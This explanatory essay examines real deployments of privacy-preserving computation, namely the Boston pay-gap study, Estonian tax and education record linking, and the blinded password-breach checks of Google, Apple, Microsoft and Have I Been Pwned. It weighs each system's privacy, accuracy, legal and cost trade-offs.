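The employees in the 2017 study made up about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. The gap is the difference between the average pay of all women and that of all men, so it reflects differences in the jobs women and men hold as well as unequal pay for the same job. It leaves out bonuses and other performance pay. With these included, the gap was 30 cents in 2023 and 18 cents in 2025.

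Seven sessions in ten years are good evidence that the Council values the results. Employers benefit too, because they can compare their own gaps with the average. Himmelsbach and colleagues reported that each participant also receives a private ranking, though sums alone could not produce one. They found that the project took two years to launch, mostly because of the time spent explaining the system and making it easy to use. Running it has cost little, but the university supplied its engineers at a reduced price, and federal research grants paid for much of the development.

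### How much of the fall could come from changing volunteers?

The reported gap fell by nine cents between 2023 and 2025. Different employers may have volunteered in each year, which can change the gap even if nobody's pay changes.

Suppose a hospital employs 60 women who earn 70 on average and an insurer employs 50 women who earn 90. Men at both earn 100. The women's overall average is about 79, so the reported gap is 21 cents on the dollar. If the hospital doesn't take part next time, the reported gap falls to 10 cents.

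Something like this may have happened in Boston. The number of employers in the study fell by only two between 2023 and 2025, but the number of employees fell by about 40,000, so one or more very large employers probably left. The 2023 report gives the pay gap in each industry but not average pay, so readers cannot calculate how the loss of, say, two hospitals would have changed the overall gap.

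Earlier results also changed too sharply to reflect pay alone, so either the participants had changed a great deal or some of the data was wrong. Nonprofits had the widest gap of any reported industry in 2021, at 39 cents, and the narrowest in 2023, at 6 cents. Women in service jobs earned 50 cents for every dollar earned by men in 2021, but $1.33 in 2023. The service category covered about 13,000 people in 2023, too many for a few employees to have caused the swing.

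The fall in men's pay is another reason for doubt. Their average base pay fell from $121,859 in 2021 to $114,368 in 2023, and then fell again while women's stayed about the same. If women still averaged roughly $90,000 in 2025, a gap of 12 cents means men averaged about $103,000, around 10% less than in 2023. Employers rarely cut pay that much. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who analysed the results with the Council, said the data could not explain why men's pay had declined.

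In the Boston.com article *Gender wage gap decreases by 43% in Greater Boston, but it's complicated* (2025), the Council's director emphasised a different cause, a 7% rise in women's share of executive leadership. But executives were only about 2% of the employees in the 2023 study. If women had replaced men in 7% of those jobs at the average pay for female executives, the overall gap would have narrowed by about one cent. Women's progress in middle management may also have narrowed the gap.

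The national pay gap, by contrast, widened. According to the Institute for Women's Policy Research's *New IWPR Analysis Reveals the Wage Gap Follows Women Everywhere*, women working full time earned 83.6 cents in weekly pay for every dollar earned by men in 2023 and 82.1 cents in 2025. Boston may differ from the country as a whole, and the two studies measure pay differently, but the national trend makes a sudden improvement in Boston harder to believe.

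A change in volunteers could therefore explain much, perhaps all, of the fall. The Council has handled this problem inconsistently. When the gap rose from 24 to 30 cents in 2019, it refused to compare the two years and called such comparisons "inherently faulty", because anonymity kept it from knowing whether the data was comparable. In 2023 it announced "a dramatic improvement" when the gap fell to 21 cents, although in an appendix it warned that participants vary and allowed only high-level comparisons.

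The Council could solve most of the problem without new cryptography. Employers could enter their figures for both the current year and the previous study in the same session, and the software could add up each set separately. Both totals would then cover the same employers.

### Mistakes that nobody can trace

Anonymity also hides mistakes. The women in the 2017 study earned a total of $7.3 billion. If an employer that paid 200 women a total of $16 million had accidentally entered $160 million, the average for all women would have risen by about $1,400, and the gap would have narrowed by about 1.5 cents on the dollar. The overall total would not have looked suspicious, and the Council could not have checked the individual entries.

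Even if the employer admitted its figures were wrong after the Council had seen the result, rerunning the computation without the employer's entry would reveal those figures, just as Carla's departure revealed her salary. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* says that recovering from incorrect submissions is often impossible. The Council claimed in its 2023 report that using payroll records eliminated concerns about misreporting. Payroll records avoid the errors people make when reporting their own pay in a survey, but not the errors a personnel department makes when filling in a form.

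The software therefore has to catch mistakes in the employer's browser, before it masks the numbers. It shows a spreadsheet modelled on a form that most large US employers already file with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), so staff can paste in figures they have prepared in that format. It highlights suspicious entries and prompts the user to check them, but it does not catch wrong numbers that look plausible.

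The Council also trains employers before each session. In 2017 it sent them a template in advance and gave them a week to submit it. Sessions now usually last about two weeks. An employer that spots a mistake during the session can submit a corrected table, which replaces the old one. To allow this, the server files each submission under a scrambled version of the sender's email address.

In the early sessions, the designers' main practical difficulties were incompatible browsers, user errors and scheduling. They later reviewed the interface for usability problems and built an improved version, but found it hard to test whether the changes had helped. Ordinary website analytics would have recorded what individual users did, weakening the confidentiality promised to employers. *From Usability to Secure Computing and Back Again*, by Qin, Lapets and colleagues, describes how they solved this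 by collecting the usage statistics through MPC as well. They could then compare how people used the two versions without tracking any one employer.

Users also can't go back to the data with a new question. The Council and the university have to agree on the analysis before a session, and the university has to write code for any new measure. After the 2016 study failed to produce figures on pay gaps by race, the Council had to collect data again the following year. The designers saw an advantage in this restriction, because employers know exactly what the Council will compute before they decide whether to take part.

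### An entry that was too large

A related project had an error that the team could partly repair. In January 2018 the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce launched the Pacesetters Initiative, which encourages larger companies to buy more from local businesses owned by ethnic minorities. That March, nine companies used a modified version of the software to add up four figures about their dealings with such businesses.

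The software accepted numbers up to 2³² − 1, or about 4.29 billion, and at least one company needed to enter a larger one. Raising the limit meant changing where the arithmetic wraps around to zero, but the other companies had already submitted data masked under the old rule. Lapets and colleagues used a more general MPC system to convert the submitted data to arithmetic that wraps at 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, without revealing it. The team learned only that the affected company's figure was above the old limit, which anyone could have inferred from its published earnings.

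They could fix this problem because the software rejected the entry and the company noticed. The software would have accepted a wrong number within the limit and included it in the total.

### The extension to Massachusetts

Massachusetts passed a pay transparency law, the Frances Perkins Workplace Equity Act, in 2024 and chose Boston University to build the data platform for it. Employers with 25 or more staff must state pay ranges in job advertisements, and those with 100 or more must also file reports with the Secretary of the Commonwealth. The state's labour department publishes combined figures from these reports.

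In Boston University's *BU Hosts Secretary Jones to Mark Workforce Equity Milestone* (2025), the Council's co-chair Evelyn Murphy described these filings as copies of those employers send to the EEOC. The standard federal form records the number of employees by sex, race and type of job, but not their pay. The state's first report, published in May 2025, accordingly described who works in Massachusetts and in which jobs, but not what they earn. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* calls the filings "wage data reports", which makes them sound like the payroll figures in the Boston study.

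Large employers must therefore give the state their headcounts in readable form, and MPC protects only their pay totals. According to the university, each employer in the state system adds random masks to its pay totals, sends the masked totals to the university and sends the masks to an independent third party. The third party sends the university only the sum of the masks, which the university subtracts from the sum of the masked totals to get the result. The main difference from the Boston protocol is that the university sees the result first, rather than the organisation that holds the masks. If the university and the third party colluded, they could still work out every employer's pay totals.

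Massachusetts used a legal requirement rather than cryptography to get headcounts from reluctant employers, though it helped that they already gave the same information to the federal government. Compulsory filing also removes most of the uncertainty caused by changes in which employers volunteer, at least among large employers. The pay reports could gain the same advantage if the state made participation compulsory, but they were still in preparation in mid-2025.

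## Estonia's linking of tax and education records

Estonia's government held the tax and education records that researchers wanted to link, but tax secrecy prevented them from doing so. In 2015 statisticians used MPC to link over ten million tax records with more than 600,000 education records. They also ran the study on data anonymised in the usual way, so Estonia is the best-measured case of what MPC adds over ordinary anonymisation.

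### Do students drop out because they work?

Of the students who enrolled in information and communication technology (ICT) courses between 2006 and 2012, 43% had quit by the end of 2012. Universities in ITL, an association of Estonian ICT companies and universities, suspected that firms were hiring students as early as their first year and that many then quit their degrees to work. Others thought that the growing intake included many students who found the subject too hard. The Ministry of Education and Research had records of who had graduated or quit, and the Tax and Customs Board could tell who had a job from its records of tax paid on wages.

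Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues (2016), in *Students and Taxes*, explained why researchers could not just match the two sets of records. The ministry could give researchers its data under a non-disclosure agreement, but the tax board could not, because the Taxation Act allows only a few listed organisations to receive individual tax data for analysis. For everyone else, the board's policy was to release incomes only for groups of at least three people with the same characteristics, in an order that hid who earned what. A survey would have avoided these restrictions, but it would have been expensive, and students ashamed of dropping out might not have answered honestly.

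### Linking records that nobody could read

The education ministry and the tax board split every value into secret shares on their own computers and distributed the shares among three computing parties: the Ministry of Finance's IT centre, the state's Information System Authority and Cybernetica. The three parties ran Cybernetica's MPC software, Sharemind. Statisticians at the Estonian Center for Applied Research (CentAR) sent queries to the servers and received only aggregate results. The protocol had semi-honest security.

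One step took place outside MPC. The ministry sent the students' ID codes directly to the tax board so the board could pick out their tax records, which meant the board learned who was in the study. Without this step, the servers would have had to process the tax payments of the whole population.

The tax data had a separate row for each source of income in each month, so a student with two jobs all year had 24 rows. The servers had to add up each person's income without revealing whose it was. They first shuffled all the rows in hidden form, so that nobody could trace a row to its original position. Then they encrypted the ID codes, still within the MPC, and revealed only the encrypted versions. Identical codes had identical encrypted versions, which showed that, say, rows 3, 17 and 40 belonged to the same person, but not who that person was. This also revealed how many rows each person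 had, which adding dummy rows could have hidden.

To compare students at the same stage, the servers also had to shift each person's list of yearly incomes by a hidden number of places, so that the first column held the income from the year that person enrolled, such as 2007 or 2010.

Preparing the data this way took 385 hours, or 16 days. In the laboratory, where the servers shared a local network, preparing a larger set of artificial data had taken 60 hours.

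Mistakes caused further delays. The software treated the sum of a number and a blank as a blank, so most students at first appeared to have no income. Rerunning the steps took six days, and an analyst then used the old script by accident, which added another eight. Someone looking at readable data would probably have noticed a column of missing incomes immediately. A later mistake mixed up the codes for students who had graduated, quit or were still studying. The charts looked plausible, so the statisticians noticed the mistake very late and could not redo all the charts before the computing parties deleted the data on the agreed date.

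Having independent operators also caused delays. The servers needed about 25 restarts, mostly because the statisticians' internet connection kept failing, and each restart could take a working day because three organisations had to act.

### What the study found

On average, 60% of all students worked between 2006 and 2013. ICT students on bachelor's courses did not work more than other students, but those on master's courses did. Most of the ICT bachelor's students who had jobs did not work for the companies accused of luring them away. Only 20% to 25% of third-year ICT students worked in the ICT sector.

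This is good evidence against the original suspicion. ICT students on bachelor's courses graduated on time less often than others, and the reason can't be that more of them had jobs. However, the study doesn't show that working does no harm. The same job might reduce a computing student's chances of graduating on time more than a history student's. The statisticians could have compared ICT students who worked with those who did not, but the published list of queries includes no such comparison of graduation rates. The developers had added a suitable method, logistic regression, but the project had no time to use it. Cybernetica's *Track Big Data For Governments and Education* nevertheless reports "no relation between working during studies and not graduating on time", a stronger claim than the published analysis supports.

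### How much the usual method lost

The usual method, 3-anonymisation, removes everyone who shares their combination of characteristics with fewer than two other people. Suppose five students start a course in 2008. Three graduate in 2011 and two drop out in 2010. The method removes the two dropouts because their group is too small, so the course appears to have a perfect graduation rate.

CentAR's statisticians reported their comparison in *Using k-anonymization for registry data* (Anspal, Kaska and Seppo, 2017). The table combines their figures with those of Bogdanov and colleagues and with results from an earlier trial, which Bogdanov presented in *Smarter decisions with no privacy breaches*.

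| Version of the data | Students | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in 2014 | Master's | 54% |
| Trial in 2014 | PhD | 78% |
| Groups of three required in the tax data as well | All | 84–97% |
| Final version | Bachelor's, ICT | 9% (4,248 reduced to 3,878) |
| Final version | Bachelor's, other subjects | 14% (53,113 reduced to 45,527) |

The statisticians limited the final losses by leaving out age, sex and whether a student was full-time. Other subjects lost more students than ICT because they had more small courses. Bogdanov and colleagues put the losses at 10% to 30% across all the groups in the final version.

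In 2009, 40% of second-year ICT students had jobs according to the MPC study, but only 32% according to the anonymised one. Bogdanov and colleagues reported that such differences ranged from 4% to 13%, presumably in percentage points. Both versions still showed that ICT students on bachelor's courses worked less than others in most years, so the main conclusion would have been the same without MPC.

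The missing students probably don't explain the whole difference in 2009. Even if all of the 9% removed had been working, their removal would have lowered a rate of 40% only to 34%. The 9% is an average, and that year group may have lost more, but imprecise dates probably also contributed to the difference. The anonymised data gave only the year a student enrolled or left, so the statisticians couldn't always tell whether someone had held a job while studying. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole method, including its coarser data, and not just the effect of removing people.

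The method could also have performed better. Anspal and colleagues acknowledged that they could have merged small courses instead of dropping the students, but they wanted a single complete dataset for all their questions. They also described an earlier Estonian study of job training that used 3-anonymised data and reached much the same results as another study with full access. Some data owners elsewhere let researchers analyse complete records in a secure room, so no one has to be dropped. Compared with that arrangement, MPC would not improve accuracy and would only reduce the number of people who can see the records.

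Still, Estonia offers the best comparison so far of MPC with conventional methods, because the same statisticians answered the same question both ways. Nobody ran the Danish auction with a conventional auctioneer or the Boston study with an ordinary database. The gain in Estonia came from applying the rule of three at a different point. The MPC software also withheld any result based on fewer than three people, but students with rare characteristics still counted towards the larger totals.

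### How the study won approval

The researchers applied to Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate with a description of every data field, a diagram of the process and a memo explaining MPC. After a lengthy review and a meeting, the Inspectorate concluded in January 2014 that "no processing of personal data or sensitive personal data will be taking place", so the study needed no permit.

Persuading the tax board, which had its own duty of secrecy, took another year. The Ministry of Finance's IT centre, which processes tax data for the board, demanded the full source code. Its staff reviewed the code and ran the system internally to see what an analyst could learn from queries. They found the software well engineered but lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so they accepted it because other researchers had reviewed it. The board's internal control department checked the contracts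 and the risk analysis before the board agreed to release real data.

The IT centre, the tax board's own data processor, also ran one of the three servers. The other two could not continue without it, so the centre could end the study at any time by switching its server off. This gave the centre practical control over the data, which a non-disclosure agreement would not have done.

The Ministry of Education had no server, so it relied on a contract with the three computing parties. They promised to compute only the agreed functions, not to collude, and to delete the data on a fixed date. Boston's designers had wanted a similar promise. A separate contract covered the transfer of student IDs, which clearly did involve personal data.

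These safeguards worked well against a curious analyst or a single careless agency, but less well against the state, because two of the three computing parties were state bodies.

In a second study, CentAR compared the employment of graduates with special educational needs from general schools with that of graduates from special schools. Cybernetica's *National special education data analysed securely* reports that the tax board and the education ministry each hosted a server this time, and Zone, a cloud company, hosted the third. The servers selected the sample within the MPC, which further reduced the need to process personal data in readable form. The project shows that the agencies were willing to use MPC again, but because Zone sponsored it, it is weak evidence that they would have paid the full cost.

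### Would the legal finding stand today?

The Inspectorate's finding was valuable because it made the study exempt from data protection rules, not just compliant with them. Legal researchers at the University of Göttingen later agreed, but warned that each new study would need its own check. Both the Inspectorate and the researchers applied the law that preceded the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018.

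Part of the finding was always doubtful, because the ministry and the tax board held records about identifiable people and processed personal data when they selected those records and split them into pieces. It is harder to tell whether the pieces were still personal data once they reached the servers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar question in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. Only the Board could match the codes to names. The Court held that such data may not be personal for a recipient who can't undo the coding or identify people in another way, such as by comparing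 the data with other sources.

This reasoning favours MPC, because a comment may contain clues about its author, whereas a single piece of a secret-shared value contains none. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes a contrasting case in which France's highest administrative court ruled that medical records with codes in place of names were still personal data, because investigators could reconstruct patients' treatment from the ages, dates and prescriptions.

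But the operators of the MPC servers could still collude. The Court accepted that the risk of identification can be insignificant if identification is illegal or would take disproportionate effort. Combining the pieces takes very little effort, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give the operators' promise not to combine them.

Under the ruling, the organisations that supply the data also have duties. The Court held that the Board should have told people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, because the comments were personal data for the Board, whether or not they were also personal data for Deloitte. By the same reasoning, a ministry that collects data from people and already plans to send it to MPC servers may have to tell them who runs the servers.

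The most serious difficulty comes from the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. Under the draft, when an organisation processes data on someone else's behalf, regulators should judge whether the data is personal from the perspective of whoever decides how and why to process it. Data that is personal for a ministry is then also personal for its contractor, even if the contractor can't identify anybody. The aim is to stop organisations from escaping the rules by outsourcing.

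The Estonian servers appear to fit this description, since their operators had agreed to compute specified functions on the agencies' data. The operators could argue that they were independent because each could refuse a query, but this might not help them. An organisation that helps decide the purpose of the processing can share legal responsibility for it without having access to the data, as the EDPB noted, citing an earlier ruling.

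If the EDPB's view prevails, the Inspectorate's finding would probably no longer hold. The study could still be lawful, but the agencies would need a legal basis for it, and the computing parties would have the duties of data processors, such as reporting breaches. MPC would count as a strong security measure, but using it would not exempt the study from the GDPR. The practical change might be small, since the Estonian parties had already signed contracts and reviewed the risks. Tax secrecy would remain a separate question under Estonian law.

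The guidelines are not final. The EDPB invited comments until 30 October 2026, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026). The European Commission has proposed a new definition of personal data based on its own reading of the ruling, but the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected this approach in February 2026, as Stalla-Bourdillon reported.

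### The industry benchmark that dropped MPC

An earlier Estonian project had ended after two rounds. The government published companies' financial figures once a year, when they were already more than six months old, and ITL's members wanted to compare their finances more often. ITL planned to collect each company's revenue, number of employees, exports and other figures, remove the names and sort each column separately. But ITL's board, made up of the heads of competing companies, would have had access to the original data.

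In 2011 the association used Sharemind to do the sorting instead (Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson, *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis*). Three member companies provided servers for free. To save them work, one administrator set up all three servers and regularly ran the computations. Talviste acknowledged that this person could have recombined the original data, so the companies, which did not fully trust the board, had to trust the administrator completely.

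The output also limited the privacy benefit, because the board still received every value in each sorted column and members then saw the report. Anyone who knew which company was the largest could probably have recognised its revenue at the top of the list.

Of the twelve members who answered a survey during the second round, seven said they had submitted their data because of the security measures, and five said they would have submitted it anyway. These answers suggest that MPC encouraged some companies to take part. Yet after two rounds, the board decided it did not need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method. Talviste did not report whether the seven companies kept contributing, so it is unclear whether they had overstated their concerns or the association accepted a less complete benchmark.

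### The tax-fraud detector that was never used

The Estonian tax board also considered using MPC to detect value-added tax (VAT) fraud, which was costing the country over 220 million euros a year. In 2013 parliament passed a law requiring companies to report their transactions with any partner if these exceeded 1,000 euros in a month. The president vetoed it, objecting partly to "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

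Cybernetica then built a prototype that could analyse the transactions without revealing them, as described in Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*. The tax board, the Estonian Traders Association and a state registry centre would each run a server. If a builder reported buying 15,000 euros' worth of goods from a supplier, but the supplier reported selling the builder only 10,000 euros' worth, the servers would flag the builder, who might be claiming back too much VAT. The tax board would see only the risk scores and could then request the records of suspicious companies.

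The tax board's representatives accepted that MPC would protect the data better than existing technology. But its risk analysts objected that all the computing parties would have to know how the system chose its suspects. The board normally kept these methods secret, and it would have to share them with an association of the companies it was checking. MPC can also hide the function it computes, but the available techniques were too inefficient. The board's director general liked the idea of being more open with taxpayers, but said that it would require major changes to how the board analysed risk.

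Speed was another concern. The developers estimated the prototype would need ten days to process a month's transactions on hardware costing about 20,000 euros, whereas the board processed VAT returns in three days. They expected to make it about ten times faster. Cybernetica's *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies* later reported that rented cloud servers could keep costs down, but the board had not been very worried about the price of hardware.

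The government eventually overcame the political obstacle without cryptography. It gave companies more time to prepare and addressed other complaints, and the president let the revised law pass. The tax board went ahead with an unencrypted system for late 2014 and agreed only to consider MPC for future projects.

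## Matching lists in private: stolen passwords and advertising sales

The Danish auction, the Boston study and the Estonian projects all relied on separate organisations to run servers without colluding. Two parties that only want to compare lists do not need outside operators, because private set intersection (PSI) lets them exchange protected versions of their lists directly. Google has used PSI to warn people that their passwords have been stolen, and to work out how much people who saw an advertisement later spent with the advertiser.

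### Matching with secret powers

Suppose a website showed an advertisement for shoes to Anna, Ben and Carla, and a shop sold the shoes to Ben, Carla and David. The two businesses want to know how many people are on both lists. They could replace each email address with a hash, a number that a public formula produces from the address, and compare the hashes. But the website could also hash millions of other addresses and check them against the shop's list, which would soon identify David.

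To prevent this, each side blinds its hashes by raising them to a secret power. Suppose the website's secret power is 3, the shop's is 5, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 47. Ben's hash is 7, so the website computes 7³ = 343, which leaves a remainder of 14. The website sends its three blinded hashes to the shop, which raises them to the fifth power, shuffles them and sends them back. The shop also sends its own hashes, raised to the fifth power, and the website cubes them.

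| | Hash | Website's power only | Shop's power only | Both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 8 | – | 9 |
| Ben | 7 | 14 | 28 | 3 |
| Carla | 4 | 17 | 37 | 34 |
| David | 21 | – | 36 | 32 |

Applying the two powers in either order gives the fifteenth power, so Ben becomes 3 on both lists and Carla becomes 34. The website now has 3, 9 and 34 from its own list and 3, 32 and 34 from the shop's, and it counts two matches. Because the shop shuffled the entries, the website can't tell which two people matched.

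In this tiny example, anyone could find the secret powers by trying them all. Real systems use elliptic curves, which have far too many possible powers to try, and nobody knows an efficient way to distinguish the blinded entries from random ones.

### Checking a password without sending it

Thieves who steal usernames and passwords from one website try them on others, because many people reuse passwords. By 2019 Google had gathered more than four billion stolen username and password pairs that were circulating online. It already reset its own users' passwords when they appeared in such collections. *Protect your accounts from data breaches with Password Checkup* (Pullman, Thomas and Bursztein, 2019) reports that this had helped to protect 110 million people in two years. Google could not do the same for accounts at a bank or a shop, because customers would have had to send Google their passwords.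 Publishing the list for customers to check would have helped the thieves.

Password Checkup, a browser extension that Google released in February 2019, used PSI to avoid both problems. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps. When Ben logs in to a shop's website, the extension hashes his username and password together, using a deliberately slow function that needs 256 megabytes of memory. It blinds the hash with a new secret power and sends the result to Google, along with the first 16 bits of the unblinded hash. Google has divided its list into 65,536 sections, one for each possible 16-bit prefix, and uses the prefix it receives to pick the right section.

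Suppose the hash is 7 and the extension's secret power is 3, so Google receives 14. Google raises this to its secret power, 5, and gets 3. It sends back the 3 and every entry in the section, each already raised to the fifth power. The extension then removes its own power by raising 3 to the eighth power, which gives 28. Cubing a number and then raising the result to the eighth power gives the number's 24th power, which for the hashes in this example is the original number, so 28 is 7 raised only to Google's power. If 28 is in the section, thieves have Ben's username and password.

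The extension makes this comparison on Ben's computer, so Google does not learn the answer. Ben can't read the other entries because he does not know Google's secret power.

The prefix is a compromise between privacy and cost. The whole list was about 110 gigabytes, far too much to send at every login, while an average section was less than two megabytes. Shortening the prefix by one bit would have hidden each login among twice as many possibilities but nearly doubled the cost. A thousand checks cost about 19 cents, nearly all for sending data. Thomas and colleagues estimated that serving half a million users would cost $85,500 a year, or about 17 cents per user.

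### How people responded to the warnings

In the first four weeks, 667,716 people installed the extension and it checked 21 million logins. A typical check took 8.5 seconds, and the user could keep browsing meanwhile. About 1.5% of the logins used a stolen username and password, ranging from 0.2% on government sites to 6.3% on entertainment sites. The overall figure is probably too low for the general public, because the extension counted each stolen password only once but counted safe logins every time. People who install such an extension are also likely to be more careful than average.

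Users changed their password after 26% of the warnings and chose to ignore another 26%. The rest, about half, had led to neither by the end of the four weeks. The extension recorded a change when the same username appeared with a different password, so it may have counted some typing errors. But the share of passwords with the highest strength score rose from 3% to 39% after the changes, which typing errors could not explain. The study had no comparison group, but few users could have known without a warning which of their passwords had been stolen.

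PSI found the stolen passwords, but most of them stayed in use. Thomas and colleagues suggested automating password changes as future work. Security Boulevard's *Apple feature will automatically change compromised passwords* (2026) reports that Apple has since announced a feature that does this for eligible accounts.

### A simpler lookup

Have I Been Pwned, a free service run by the security specialist Troy Hunt, checks passwords without any blinding. The user's software hashes the password and sends the first five characters (20 bits) of the hash. The server finds every stolen password's hash that starts with those characters and returns the rest of each one, and the software checks whether the user's hash is among them.

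The hash of "password", for example, starts with 5BAA6. orthogonal.info's *Check If a Password Was Breached Without Sending It (HIBP k-Anonymity)* reports that a query for this prefix returned 1,977 hashes, each with the number of times its password had appeared in stolen data. The count for "password" was more than 52 million.

This design gives the hashes of stolen passwords to anyone who asks. Hunt accepts this because the passwords are already public, and he lets people download the whole list. In return, the service is simple and fast, because its infrastructure provider, Cloudflare, can store the answers close to users. Hunt reports in *Processing 630 Million More Pwned Passwords, Courtesy of the FBI* that the service now handles nearly 7,000 lookups a second. The FBI supplies passwords that it finds during investigations. Of the 630 million passwords in that batch, 46 million were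 new to the service.

### What a prefix gives away

The prefix 5BAA6 matches 1,977 passwords, but it hides the user's choice poorly. One match, "password", has appeared 52 million times, while others have appeared 15 or 29 times, so anyone who sees the prefix will guess "password" first.

In *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (2019), Li, Pal and colleagues measured how much this helps an attacker. They assumed the attacker controls the server, knows the user's username and can tell which lookup came from that user. The attacker then tries to log in to the user's account with the most common passwords that match the prefix. The table shows how often this succeeded for users with no earlier passwords in the stolen data.

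| What the attacker has | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username only | 0.7% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 16-bit prefix, as in Google's extension | 17.9% | 33.4% | 59.7% |
| 20-bit prefix, as in Have I Been Pwned | 32.9% | 49.5% | 71.1% |
| Section number in Li and colleagues' design | 0.7% | 1.5% | 8.0% |

The first few guesses matter most, because many websites lock an account after about ten failures. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the assumptions favour the attacker. For instance, when a website checks passwords on behalf of its customers, the server may not be able to tell whose password each lookup concerns.

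Their own design puts copies of each common password in many sections of the list. The user's software picks one of these sections at random, so the section number no longer points to the common passwords inside it, but each lookup transfers 558 kilobytes instead of 32.

Google's extension was vulnerable even though it blinded the full hash, because the unblinded prefix was computed from both the username and the password. Thomas and colleagues had estimated that at least 357,000 pairs of usernames and passwords worldwide would share any given prefix. But an attacker who knows Ben's username can ignore pairs with other usernames. The attacker could combine Ben's username with the 655,000 most common passwords, hash each combination and keep the ten or so that match the prefix. At 0.7 seconds per hash, the hashing would take one processor about five days.

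Both research teams proposed fixing this by taking the prefix from the username alone. The prefix then reveals nothing about the password unless the username is itself a clue. This fix does not work for Have I Been Pwned's password lookup, which has no usernames to sort by.

### The checks built into browsers and phones

Google adopted the remedy when it built the check into its Chrome browser. *Better password protections in Chrome* (Nepper, Nair and colleagues, 2019) described a 24-bit prefix of the username's hash, which reduced the entries to compare from four billion to about 250. Kwong, Wang and colleagues found in *Checking Passwords on Leaky Computers* that, by version 106, Chrome ran the check by default with a 26-bit prefix.

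The longer prefix made the check more efficient but weakened the protection of usernames. Thomas and colleagues had originally wanted each request to match more than 50,000 possible usernames. If there are 3.9 billion usernames worldwide, as they estimated, a 16-bit prefix matches about 60,000, a 24-bit prefix about 230 and a 26-bit prefix about 60. Nepper and colleagues said the username "remains anonymous", which overstates the protection a group of 230 provides, especially since Google also receives the user's internet address. The blinding still hides the password.

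Kwong and colleagues also showed that a sound protocol can leak information through the software that runs it. Chrome's slow hash function read different parts of the computer's memory depending on the password. A malicious program on the same computer could watch these patterns, which often revealed enough about a common password for an attacker to log in at the first attempt. A second attack removed the blinding, but it also required access to the messages sent to Google. Google fixed the flaw behind the second attack but initially left the hash function unchanged because it considered the risk to users minimal.

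Microsoft's Edge browser has a similar feature. Microsoft Research's *Password Monitor* described the design in 2021. In that design, Edge first obtains a hash that only the server can compute, without showing the server the password. Edge then encrypts the hash with homomorphic encryption, and the server compares it with about 60,000 entries that share a 16-bit username prefix and returns an encrypted yes or no. The server does more computing, but the user doesn't have to download the entries. Microsoft still offers the feature on Windows and macOS, but its current help page says only that Edge hashes and encrypts the passwords, so the design may have changed.

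Apple's devices check passwords without usernames. Apple's *Password Monitoring* describes a blinded lookup much like Google's, with about 1.5 billion passwords in 32,768 sections. The device selects a section by sending a 15-bit prefix derived from the password, which is the weakness that Google removed. Apple reduces the risk by storing the most commonly leaked passwords on the device, so the device never sends a prefix for those. The less common passwords are harder to guess. Each device also checks a fixed number of passwords at a time, adding random ones if the user has too few, which hides how many the user has.

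How well this works depends on the length of the list on the device, which Apple's description doesn't give. Li and colleagues proved that a prefix can make each guess worth at most as many ordinary guesses as there are sections. With Apple's prefix, ten guesses could therefore be worth up to about 330,000 ordinary ones. If the list on the device held only a few thousand passwords, an attacker could still make good use of the prefix. Apple still uses the feature to flag leaked passwords.

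### Did password checks need cryptography?

Password checks were possible without private set intersection (PSI). Have I Been Pwned, which the password manager 1Password used, was already running when Google released its extension. PasswordPing, a commercial service, could check a username and password together, but it sent back hashes that matched a prefix, so a dishonest client could try to crack them.

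PSI improved the checks in two ways. It let Google look for the exact pair of username and password, whereas Have I Been Pwned also warns people whose password leaked from someone else's account. Thomas and colleagues worried that too many unnecessary warnings would teach users to ignore them. Blinding also stopped clients from collecting the stolen entries, which would matter more for a list that was not already public.

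The strongest case for PSI is that it let Google check almost everyone's passwords by default. Few people would have accepted a browser that sent Google their banking passwords in readable form, and receiving them would have been a serious liability for Google. But a prefix lookup without blinding might also have been acceptable, so this doesn't prove that the service needed PSI.

Users still have to trust Google, because it writes Chrome and could make the browser copy the passwords they type. PSI gives better protection against a thief who breaks into Google's servers, a curious employee or a court order, because the servers never receive the passwords.

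### Probing for stolen passwords

A thief could use a password check to discover other people's passwords. If the thief submits Ben's username with one password after another, a positive answer reveals a password that Ben has used. PSI does not prevent this because each request follows the protocol. Even a trusted party would answer these requests unless it checked that the username belonged to the person asking.

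Google wanted anyone to be able to use the service without an account, so it did not require users to prove who they were. It relied on the slow hash to slow down guessing. Blinding also helps, because a thief must ask Google to apply its secret power to each guess before testing it against the downloaded entries. Thomas and colleagues wanted every guess to take more than a second, but efficient software needed only about 0.7 seconds, and a thief could use many computers. Li and colleagues recommended also limiting requests from each internet address.

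The best protection is that most of the stolen data is already public, so a determined thief can download it instead of guessing. Companies that use blinded lookups to screen DNA orders can't rely on this because their list of hazards is secret.

The server can also lie. It could leave a stolen password out of the list so that the user keeps it, or falsely report a strong password as stolen, hoping the user picks a weaker one. Li and colleagues suggested monitoring the server's answers to catch this. For example, anyone could submit passwords known to be in the public collections and check whether the server reports them as stolen.

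### Adding up sales

Advertisers want to know how much people spend after seeing an advertisement. *On Deploying Secure Computing* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, 2020) described private intersection-sum, a form of PSI that Google had used for this purpose for several years. It attaches encrypted amounts to the blinded lists.

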